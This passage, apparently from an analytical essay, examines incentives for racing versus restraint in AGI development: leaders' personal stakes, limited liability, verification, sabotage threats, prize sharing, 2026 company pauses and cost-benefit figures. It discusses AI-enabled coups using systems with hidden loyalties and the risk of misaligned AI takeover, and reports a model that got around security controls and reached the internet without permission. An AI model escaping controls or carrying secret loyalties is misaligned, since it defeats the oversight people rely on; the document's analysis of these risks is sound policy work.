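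Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, also explain the peace between democracies by what happens to leaders, but from almost the opposite premise. They argue that a democratic leader's job depends less on the result of a war than a dictator's does, and that losing it is less dangerous, so a democratic leader can risk concessions that a dictator can't. About 8% of leaders who leave office in a regular way then suffer exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those forced out irregularly. They report that their model also successfully predicts which kinds of undemocratic regime get into wars.

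Both theories fit the fact that democracies rarely fight each other, so that fact can't show which is right. But they imply different answers about which leader is the safest opponent in a nuclear crisis. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it is one whom a failed war would ruin, while for Debs and Goemans, it is one who could back down and still expect a comfortable retirement.

A leader who already faces ruin is the most dangerous case in either theory. Suppose a ruler is losing a war, and his country would lose 100 if he settled now. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of recovering everything and an 80% chance of a defeat in which the country loses 300, so its expected loss is 240. But he will go to prison if he either settles or is defeated, which he counts as a loss of 50. He therefore loses 50 by settling and expects to lose only 40 by fighting on. Since a worse defeat doesn't add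 to his punishment, its size doesn't affect his choice. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

Nuclear retaliation might not deter this ruler either. If he expects his enemies to kill him after a conventional defeat, retaliation can't make his own fate worse, so for him even a small chance that a limited nuclear strike would make them back down is worth taking. But he needs officers to carry out the order, and they may still have futures to protect.

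Safe exile would give a leader something to lose. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*, even notoriously brutal rulers could once retire abroad without fear of prosecution. Leaders who have presided over mass atrocities now have to worry that exile will eventually end in prison, so they hold on to power, sometimes until they are killed or captured. Jackson and Morelli leave personal payments to leaders out of their model, though they note that such payments could achieve more than payments to the country. Safe exile is a personal benefit of this kind, but international justice has made it harder to promise credibly.

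### Legislators with sons, and legislators with daughters

It is hard to test whether personal stakes change a leader's decisions, because leaders with different stakes usually differ in other ways too. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017), in *No Kin in the Game*, found an unusually clean comparison in the United States Congress's votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, a period covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The government could draft a legislator's son of the right age but didn't draft daughters, and whether a legislator's child of that age is a son or a daughter is close to random.

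The main sample has 2,287 legislators and 140 votes whose direction was clear. Legislators with a draft-age son were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than legislators with a daughter of the same age. Average support was 58%. Legislators with draft-age sons were no less likely to side with foreign policy hawks on measures unrelated to the draft.

A legislator was about 13 percentage points more likely to support conscription a year after his youngest son became too old for the draft than a year before. If the danger to their sons had changed legislators' votes by making them think harder about what conscription does to families in general, they should have kept their new views after their sons were safe. McGuirk and colleagues conclude that private interest affected the votes, separately from ideology or the wish to be re-elected.

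This is the best direct evidence that people vote more readily for a danger that will fall on somebody else's children. The effect is only moderate. Many legislators with sons at risk still voted for the draft, so convictions and party loyalty clearly mattered a great deal. Conscription also threatened a particular young man within months, and a legislator might respond less to a small chance of nuclear war or an AI disaster at some unknown date.

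### Owners who can lose only what they put in

The people who would gain most from AGI are the founders and executives who own large parts of the companies building it, early investors, and whichever officials end up controlling it. Limited liability protects the owners from much of the loss, because if a company owes more than it can pay, its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

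Suppose a company worth 50 takes on the project with a 10% risk of a disaster that costs the world 2,000, and its owners would gain 40 from success. If they had to pay for all the harm, their expected value would be 36 − 200 = −164. With limited liability, the victims share whatever the bankrupt company still has, so the owners lose 50 whether the victims lost 100 or 20,000. Their expected value is then 36 − 5 = 31, and they can expect to profit at any risk up to 44%, compared with about 2% if they were fully liable. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay the full damages a court might order.

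Insurance often makes owners pay for such risks in advance. An insurer that faced a 10% chance of paying out 2,000 would charge at least 200, which is more than the owners could hope to gain, so they would drop the project. But no insurer has enough money to cover a disaster that kills millions, and there are no past AGI disasters on which to base a premium. A company that doesn't have to insure against the whole harm has no selfish reason to do so. Governments could change this with stricter liability, compulsory insurance or a rule for sharing the prize.

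Some owners are less protected from losses than others. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would see all of them fall in a global disaster. If it owns 1% of everything, its share of the losses is about as large as its share of the gains, so it should want AI companies to be careful. Founders, by contrast, usually have most of their wealth in one company. Executives paid in stock options can buy shares later at a fixed price, so they profit if the price rises and owe nothing if it falls. An early investor can sell before anything goes wrong, keep the gain, and face the disaster like any other member of the public.

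Limited liability covers debts but not crimes, so an executive could still go to prison for a disaster. That threat is much stronger for someone with a lot to lose than for someone whose company is about to fail.

### A prize that includes power

For some people the gain might be control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

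The online summary *AI-enabled coups* explains that coups are difficult now because even dictators rely on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to maintain their power, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their work might be loyal to one leader alone, and they would not refuse. Someone who helped to develop the systems could also give them secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few senior people could keep the strongest systems for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to themselves. In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described how a coup might then happen: plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

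In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, would shrink almost to nothing. A ruler who needs no supporters doesn't have to offer them good policy or even private rewards. Officers could also no longer stop a desperate leader by refusing his order.

The prospect of seizing power also makes winning worth more to the winner. In the gamble at the start, the decider received 20 of the 100 that success was worth. If he could take all of it, the highest risk he should accept would rise from 50% to 83%, while everyone else would have nothing to gain. A national leader would also add more risk to stay ahead of a foreign rival. In the earlier AGI race example, a country that valued winning at 100 should race only if that added less than 12 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If winning is worth 500 to its leader because he would rule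 afterwards, and the other numbers stay the same, his limit is 20 points. Rivals inside one country would also have reason to hurry, since a general who expects a company's chief executive to seize power may want to do it first.

In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because he would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to control it. Suppose that sharing control gives the decider 20 units of the gain with a 10% risk of disaster, while seizing power gives him 80 with a 40% risk. If he has 20 to lose, seizing power is worth 40 to him on average and sharing is worth 16. If he has 180 to lose, seizing power is worth −24 and sharing is worth 0. The commenter's warning would therefore deter someone who values his life highly, but would have little effect on someone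 who thinks he has little to lose.

Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, so the report rests on reasoning about systems that don't yet exist. It can affect the race even if it's wrong, because an official who thinks it might be right sees more to gain from winning. Several of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would reduce that gain. They want AI projects to give several parties access to their strongest systems, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

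### Would the people who decide share the disaster?

But human extinction would kill owners and presidents too. A billionaire may well value his own life far more than another billion, since extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Suppose that success is still worth 20 to the decider and that he values his life at 2,000. He should then refuse any risk of extinction above 1%. Someone who hopes that AGI will let him live for centuries might accept far more, as Bostrom's limits imply.

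But extinction makes only the losses equal. An ordinary person who would gain 2 from the same success, and values life just as highly, should refuse any risk above 0.1%. The decider would therefore still accept ten times as much risk as this person, even though both would die if it failed.

The reply is much weaker for disasters that most people would survive. A disaster that kills one person in a hundred gives the decider roughly a 1% chance of dying, so his average loss is 20, as in the gamble at the start. The table shows the highest risk of each disaster that he should accept. In the last column, his money or position cuts his chance of dying to a tenth of other people's, except in a disaster that kills everyone.

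| Share of people killed | Deaths, out of about 8 billion | Highest risk he should accept | If he is well protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 1% | 1% |
| One in 10 | 800 million | 9% | 50% |
| One in 100 | 80 million | 50% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 8 million | 91% | 99% |

The leaders who start a nuclear war might well survive it. Even in Robock and Toon's largest scenario, in which more than five billion people starve, a president with a bunker and stored food could live for years.

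Caring about his family gives the decider more reason for restraint. If he has two children and values each of their lives as much as his own, his limit for extinction drops from 1% to 0.3%, and his limit for the disaster that kills one in a hundred drops from 50% to 25%. The votes of the legislators with draft-age sons suggest that this concern is real but fades once the children are out of danger, and rich and powerful people can often keep their children safe.

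Reputation matters most in disasters that leave survivors to assign blame. If disgrace adds another 100 to the decider's loss, the highest risk he would accept of a disaster that kills one in a hundred people falls from 50% to 14%. This large effect depends on the public knowing who was responsible, which may be hard to establish when several companies have built similar systems. A chief executive can also damage his reputation by holding back while competitors pull ahead, and his investors may replace him with somebody less cautious.

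Some of those who stand to gain have also asked for restraint. The heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and employees of AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for a slowdown. People who felt safe from any disaster would have little reason to ask for restraint. The employees' letter is probably the better evidence, since the 2023 statement did not require its signatories to give up anything. But a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma also prefers a joint halt to a race, and will ask for one while racing. A company in the lead might also like a slowdown that kept its rivals behind. These appeals are therefore good evidence that some insiders expect to share the loss, but only weak evidence that their companies would stop alone.

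None of the replies helps much when the person deciding thinks the disaster is very unlikely. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 10%, but he puts it at one in a thousand. If he values his own life and his children's at 6,000 in total, his expected loss is 6, against an expected gain of almost 20, so he goes ahead. Several developers are making this judgement separately, and the most optimistic of them will act first. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of being optimistic enough to go ahead, there is a 65% chance that at least one is.

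## What could make restraint pay for rivals in AI, and how much of it exists?

Warnings won't stop a developer who thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Someone would have to change what the developer can gain by racing or lose by waiting. The same is true of a government that would hold back only if its rival did. Researchers have proposed doing this through verification, threats of sabotage, liability, and sharing the prize with the loser.

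### Checking on the other side

In Abraham and colleagues' race, if haste carries a penalty of only 10 for each country, a country's payoff is 60 when both hold back, 74 when it alone speeds up, and 50 when both speed up, which makes the race a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to speed up too. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 74 − 24*d*, which is worse than holding back once *d* passes 58%, so inspectors could miss two cheats in five and still deter cheating.

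If haste does 40 units of harm to each country, neither gains by cheating while the other holds back, and the threat to an agreement is fear that the rival will speed up. Without inspectors, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance of that is below 40%. That limit rises to 57% if inspectors catch half of all cheats in time, and to 87% if they catch nine in ten. A government can then hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, because it expects to find out soon enough to respond.

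Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to inspect. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months and use as much electricity as a town. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this over searching for secret data centres, which would be hard to find.

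Knowing where chips are doesn't reveal whether they are training a new model or running an old one, because the same chips can do both. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would deal with this partly by limiting the speed of the links between chips. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group can answer a chatbot's users by itself. A data centre with slow links could therefore keep serving customers but would be poorly suited to training large models. Inspectors could also measure its power use, heat and network traffic from outside the building.

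Such limits would need constant revision. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, a treaty that allows 100,000 chips today would have to allow only about 3,000 in five years to block the same model. Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Highly capable AI could also help a cheat defeat the checks, and an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that checks able to resist this "may be very difficult" to build.

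Inspection is also politically difficult. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that countries' success in controlling technologies with both civilian and military uses depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Agreements are hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then have to look closely to catch cheating, and close inspection exposes secrets that governments and companies have good reasons to keep.

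AI is close to the worst case for inspection. A missile silo has no civilian use, and satellites could count silos without learning much else. But one data centre may serve shoppers, drug researchers and an air force on the same day, and no government would want its rival's inspectors to see who uses it. Slow links between chips would help inspectors tell a permitted data centre from a forbidden one without seeing so much.

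Tan thinks verification would work well while both rivals are years from AGI, but badly near the end of the race. A country that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out its own unsafe system rather than lose everything, which he calls "breakout" instability. Armstrong and colleagues found something similar in their one-shot race. Tan proposes combining verification with a share of the prize for the country in second place, so that it has less reason to panic.

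No two rival governments verify each other's AI development today. The nearest thing is the United States' one-sided restriction on selling advanced chips to China, and those controls seem to leak. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that buys heavily from the chip designer Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. China is also building its own chip industry, which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks is "probably many years behind", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, tracking the output of a few factories would cover most of the world's best chips for some time yet.

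### Threatening to break a rival's project

A country can't deter an AI accident by threatening to retaliate afterwards, but it could threaten to disable the project beforehand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control and uses it. They therefore expect states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, perhaps starting with covert sabotage, then moving to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. This prospect should deter anyone from starting such a project.

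The threat of sabotage can deter a country from building AGI, at least in theory. In Tan's example, the prize is 100, the chance of a safe system is 80%, building costs 10, and a disaster means a loss of 300 for each country. Building AGI alone is then worth 10 to the builder and −60 to a rival that waits. If the rival has a 60% chance of wrecking the project after the builder has spent the money, building is worth −2 to the builder, so a selfish country doesn't build.

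The rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Sabotage cuts its expected loss of 60 by 60%, or 36. If it would lose 1,000 in a war, sabotage is worthwhile only when the risk of starting one is below 3.6%. A rival that also expected to lose 500 if a successful builder dominated it would accept a risk of almost 28%. The threat is therefore most believable from the governments that most fear domination, which also have the strongest reasons to race.

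Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in MAIM, since mutual sabotage slows both sides while a race speeds both up. But they expect it to delay AI rather than stop it, and any attack might lead to a wider war. They worry most that companies may learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, leaving missiles as the only way to attack them. Security also weakens the deterrent. In the example, if it cuts the chance of wrecking the project from 60% to 40%, building is worth 2 again and the country goes ahead. Yet developers need that security to stop thieves from copying their models.

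Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger, but nobody, including the US and Chinese governments, has publicly defined which AI training run would justify an attack. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that people cooperate poorly when they don't know where the threshold is.

### Paying the loser

Tan's race is so fierce because the follower gets nothing. If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, the pull to deploy first weakens, and it disappears for every prize too small to justify the risk when

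*S* = (1 − *s*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *s*)*D*),

where *s* is the chance of a safe system, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player and *I* the cost of deploying. With 80% safety, a cost of 10 and a disaster of 1,000, this comes to 200/410, or about 49%.

Smaller shares have surprisingly little effect. The right-hand column below gives the prize above which deploying first is better than following. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only for a prize above 512.5.

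| Loser's share of the prize | Deploying first is better if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 45% | 125 |
| 48.8% | 512.5 |
| 50% | never better |

If the prize is worth 100, even a country promised 40% of it would still try to be first. If the loss from a disaster were 10,000, the promised share would have to be 49.9% to remove the incentive to race. In practice, rivals who want to remove that incentive completely have to agree to split the prize equally.

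The best-known proposal of this kind is the windfall clause, from O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), under which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous AI profits. Tan cites it as a way to raise *S*, but it would do less than it seems to if the money went to everyone. Suppose the winner gives half of the prize to the world's people equally. Each country then receives its share of that half whoever wins, so the share cancels out of the comparison, as the disaster does. Winning is still worth the other half, and the threshold rises only from 12.5 to 25. To reach 512.5, the winner would have to give away almost 98%. A windfall clause may be a good idea for fairness, but a payment meant to stop a race has to go to the rival.

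The rival also has to believe that it will get what it was promised. A country that has gained lasting dominance can break its promises, which is the problem Fearon identified between rising and declining powers. The solution would be to transfer something before anyone wins, such as shares in each other's leading companies or seats in a joint project. A decisive military advantage, though, is much harder to divide than money. Even Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win, suggested offering China some of the peaceful benefits, but a Chinese leader might reasonably ask whether the United States would keep that promise after winning.

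Nothing like this exists between countries. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Making the developer pay first

The threat of disaster doesn't restrain the rivals in Tan's race because a disaster would hurt them equally, so a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys would work better. Ordinary lawsuits can't impose that penalty, since a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe and nobody can sue after extinction. Tan suggests that a regulator collect the money beforehand. Each developer would put a large sum in escrow or into a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

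Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to each player, or 2,000 in the example, to raise the threshold to 512.5. But his formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 20% of the time. Under the rule he describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses it, so a deposit of 400 would have the same effect, though that is still four times the prize of 100. Tan admits that no company or state could post a deposit to match a global catastrophe, and he recommends deposits mainly for serious disasters that people would survive. Any deposit helps a little. A deposit of 40 that was always forfeited would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5.

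The penalty also has to apply to every rival. If only American developers must post a deposit, the Chinese threshold stays at 12.5, and American companies will tell Congress that the rule lets China win. A country might still want a deposit rule for its own protection, especially if its developers have a long lead. And a developer who expects total dominance may accept losing the deposit.

All of this depends on someone being able to certify that a system is safe. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), which reviews what Congress might do next year, quotes Nat Purser, whose research institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She said that stronger models are harder to oversee and that it's getting harder to understand why they act as they do. No law requires the kind of deposit Tan has in mind.

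### What the companies did in 2026

Calls for a slowdown in AI became common in 2026, and some companies slowed down. The table lists the main steps and how binding each was.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic makes its promise to pause depend on its lead | Conditional |
| July | *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees | An appeal, binding on nobody |
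| August and September | OpenAI pauses training | Unilateral and temporary |
| September | The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Mutual, with no limits on AI |
| September | White House accord with six companies | Joint but voluntary |
| November | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions | Mutual but unwritten |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Unilateral, and open to extension |

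Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that promise for cases in which it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A selfish leader in Roussel and colleagues' game also pauses more readily when its lead is comfortable, though critics called Anthropic's change a retreat. When several developers are close together, however, none of them has a comfortable lead.

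Another Anthropic pledge applied only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, Tech Trenches, mocks it as one "that never has to be kept". That criticism is too harsh for conditional promises in general, since treaties are made of them. But a promise that depends on every rival is less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. If five leading developers each have an independent 80% chance of joining, all five will join only about a third of the time.

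By August, several companies seemed to have slowed at once. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Drivers accept the rule because it keeps them in the same order. Siegler acknowledged that the AI companies had no such formal agreement, so any of them could move ahead of the others.

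OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. The company said this pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Both pauses fit Tan's point about private penalties quite well. An accident traced to one company brings investigations and lost customers to that company alone, which gives it a reason for restraint that a shared catastrophe doesn't.

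On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to regulate the pace together with industry, and the United States to coordinate on safety with China while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman agreed almost at once and Elon Musk expressed support, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Their replies mostly match their interests. Huang, for example, sells the chips and would get fewer orders if there were fewer new models.

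Slowing down together might be good business for AI developers. Each new model costs far more than the last, and *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article from UA.News, cites the view of Semafor's Reed Albergotti that a slower race would give investors an easier path to profit. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rivals would all do better if they held back together, but cartels work the same way, so an agreement among competitors to slow down may break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Companies may therefore be unable to make a deal that would suit them all unless a government makes it for them.

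In November Anthropic acted alone. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and presented these steps as experiments rather than lasting commitments.

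Amodei called the six-week slowdown "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his remark and the reaction of people who noticed that Google wasn't slowing down. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If a rival uses the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic could lose half of a three-month lead.

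*Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, and that it kept shipping products. These complaints about verification are fair, and they apply to every pause in the table. But the same post also supplies the best evidence against its scepticism. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that cared only about being first wouldn't have done that, though one that feared being blamed for a disaster might have.

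Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough. He wants Congress to require audits and outside evaluators, keep companies liable for harm, and stop developers from using a much more capable model to build its successor for the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could also block training or release above certain capability levels until safety had caught up. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing common standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones, and adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to UA.News, they didn't say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

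A law would solve the problem between American companies by holding them all back at once, but it wouldn't bind China. If each waiting period delayed the next model by a full 90 days, three generations of models would use up nine months, which is about the whole American lead. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the lack of a limit on China is the main weakness in Amodei's plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

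### Washington and Beijing

Trump instead signed an accord on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee to oversee the controls. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines for each company to hire its auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

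These promises don't require anyone to slow down, which is probably why rivals who disagree about pacing could all sign them. The auditors could still matter later, because a penalty for deploying an uncertified system requires someone who can certify one. By February the companies should at least have people doing related work.

President Trump doesn't want to slow down. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). In the models, someone who believes that the winner takes everything and that disaster is unlikely is in a Prisoner's Dilemma and should race. Trump's position follows from his beliefs, so better treaty design alone is unlikely to change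 it.

Congress may try to pass a law on AI. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. AP expects some sceptical Republicans to help with guardrails, but it would be remarkable if that many did.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. In September they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese text has "AI" where the American one has "SI". Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent listed the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing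 advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

These aims resemble the hotline and the accident agreement that Washington and Moscow made before they limited any weapons, and neither side gives up any of its lead by accepting them. But a government that reports an AI incident through the channel reveals what its systems can do and how badly it controls them, which was less of a problem with the nuclear hotline. Governments will therefore be tempted to stay quiet about the worst cases.

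At the summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent. No written statement after the talks included the promise (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Each side has a selfish reason to keep it, since neither wants its own machines to start a war, but neither can check whether the other does. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

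Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". Lifland wants Washington to do almost the opposite by pausing its own AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume and go as slowly as it could without losing. In a trust game, such a pause is a sensible opening move, provided it is short enough to reverse and visible enough for Beijing to believe.

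## How much would a self-interested country pay, and what does concern for others add?

A government deciding whether to pay for inspectors, safety research or a slower AI industry needs some idea of what these are worth to its own citizens. Governments face this kind of question when they set rules for road safety and air pollution. They often use cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a policy's costs and benefits in money and favours the policy if the benefits are larger.

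### Pricing a small risk

The awkward step is putting a price on deaths. Economists do this by looking at what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, which hardly anyone would sell for that amount. The evidence comes from surveys and from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers want for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

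The figure mostly measures what people will pay for their own safety, so it suits a question about self-interest. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies it to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. The paper starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 5% from full-scale nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. An American's risk of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years is then about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

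Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade and cut the risk of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. A disaster would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so the package would reduce each American's risk of dying by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that is an expected 181,500 lives saved, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

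| Assumptions | Benefit to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious, as above | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

About $300 billion of the $320 billion total (before rounding to $400 billion) would go to preventing pandemics, including a network that tests rivers and sewage for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each, so the total doesn't show that either is worth its cost. But each would only need to reduce risk slightly to be worth it. On the cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of disaster by one in 65,000.

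### Jones's much larger number

The economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

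In his model, people can spend part of their income for ten years to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of them. Some of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. When spending is fairly small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly

*W* − 1/(*ξT*),

where *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of income, *T* is the number of years, and *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. Suppose the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. The rest of a typical life is worth about 120 years of income, so *W* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6. If *ξ* is one half, the second term is 0.2. The formula then gives 40% of GDP, which is too large for the approximation to hold, and the exact answer is 15.8%.

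| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1% risk, half of it removable | 15.8% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. For example, with a risk of 0.1%, *W* is only 0.06, which is less than 0.2, so the formula gives zero spending.

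One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). That is nearly eight times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package, and it covers AI alone. The estimates differ mostly because Shulman and Thornley price a list of known measures, while Jones assumes that people can always buy more safety by spending more. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a year's GDP would eliminate, and *ξ* is a guess. If the American government thinks most of the danger lies in foreign projects, it should also assume that spending at home would remove less of the risk.

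### Doubts about the inputs

When Thornley posted the chapter online as *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord raised several objections in the comments. He pointed out that Britain has a fifth of America's population and that its government values a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefit to Britain would be about 25 times smaller. On the cautious assumptions, Britain would gain about $26 billion from a package that costs $400 billion.

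He also objected that the calculation gives an average benefit per dollar, whereas governments should ask what the last dollar buys. If the first $200 billion produced 90% of the benefits, it would yield $581 billion in benefits and the other $200 billion only $65 billion, so a careful official would fund half the package. Cost-benefit analysts also usually disapprove of large programmes that rest on speculative estimates.

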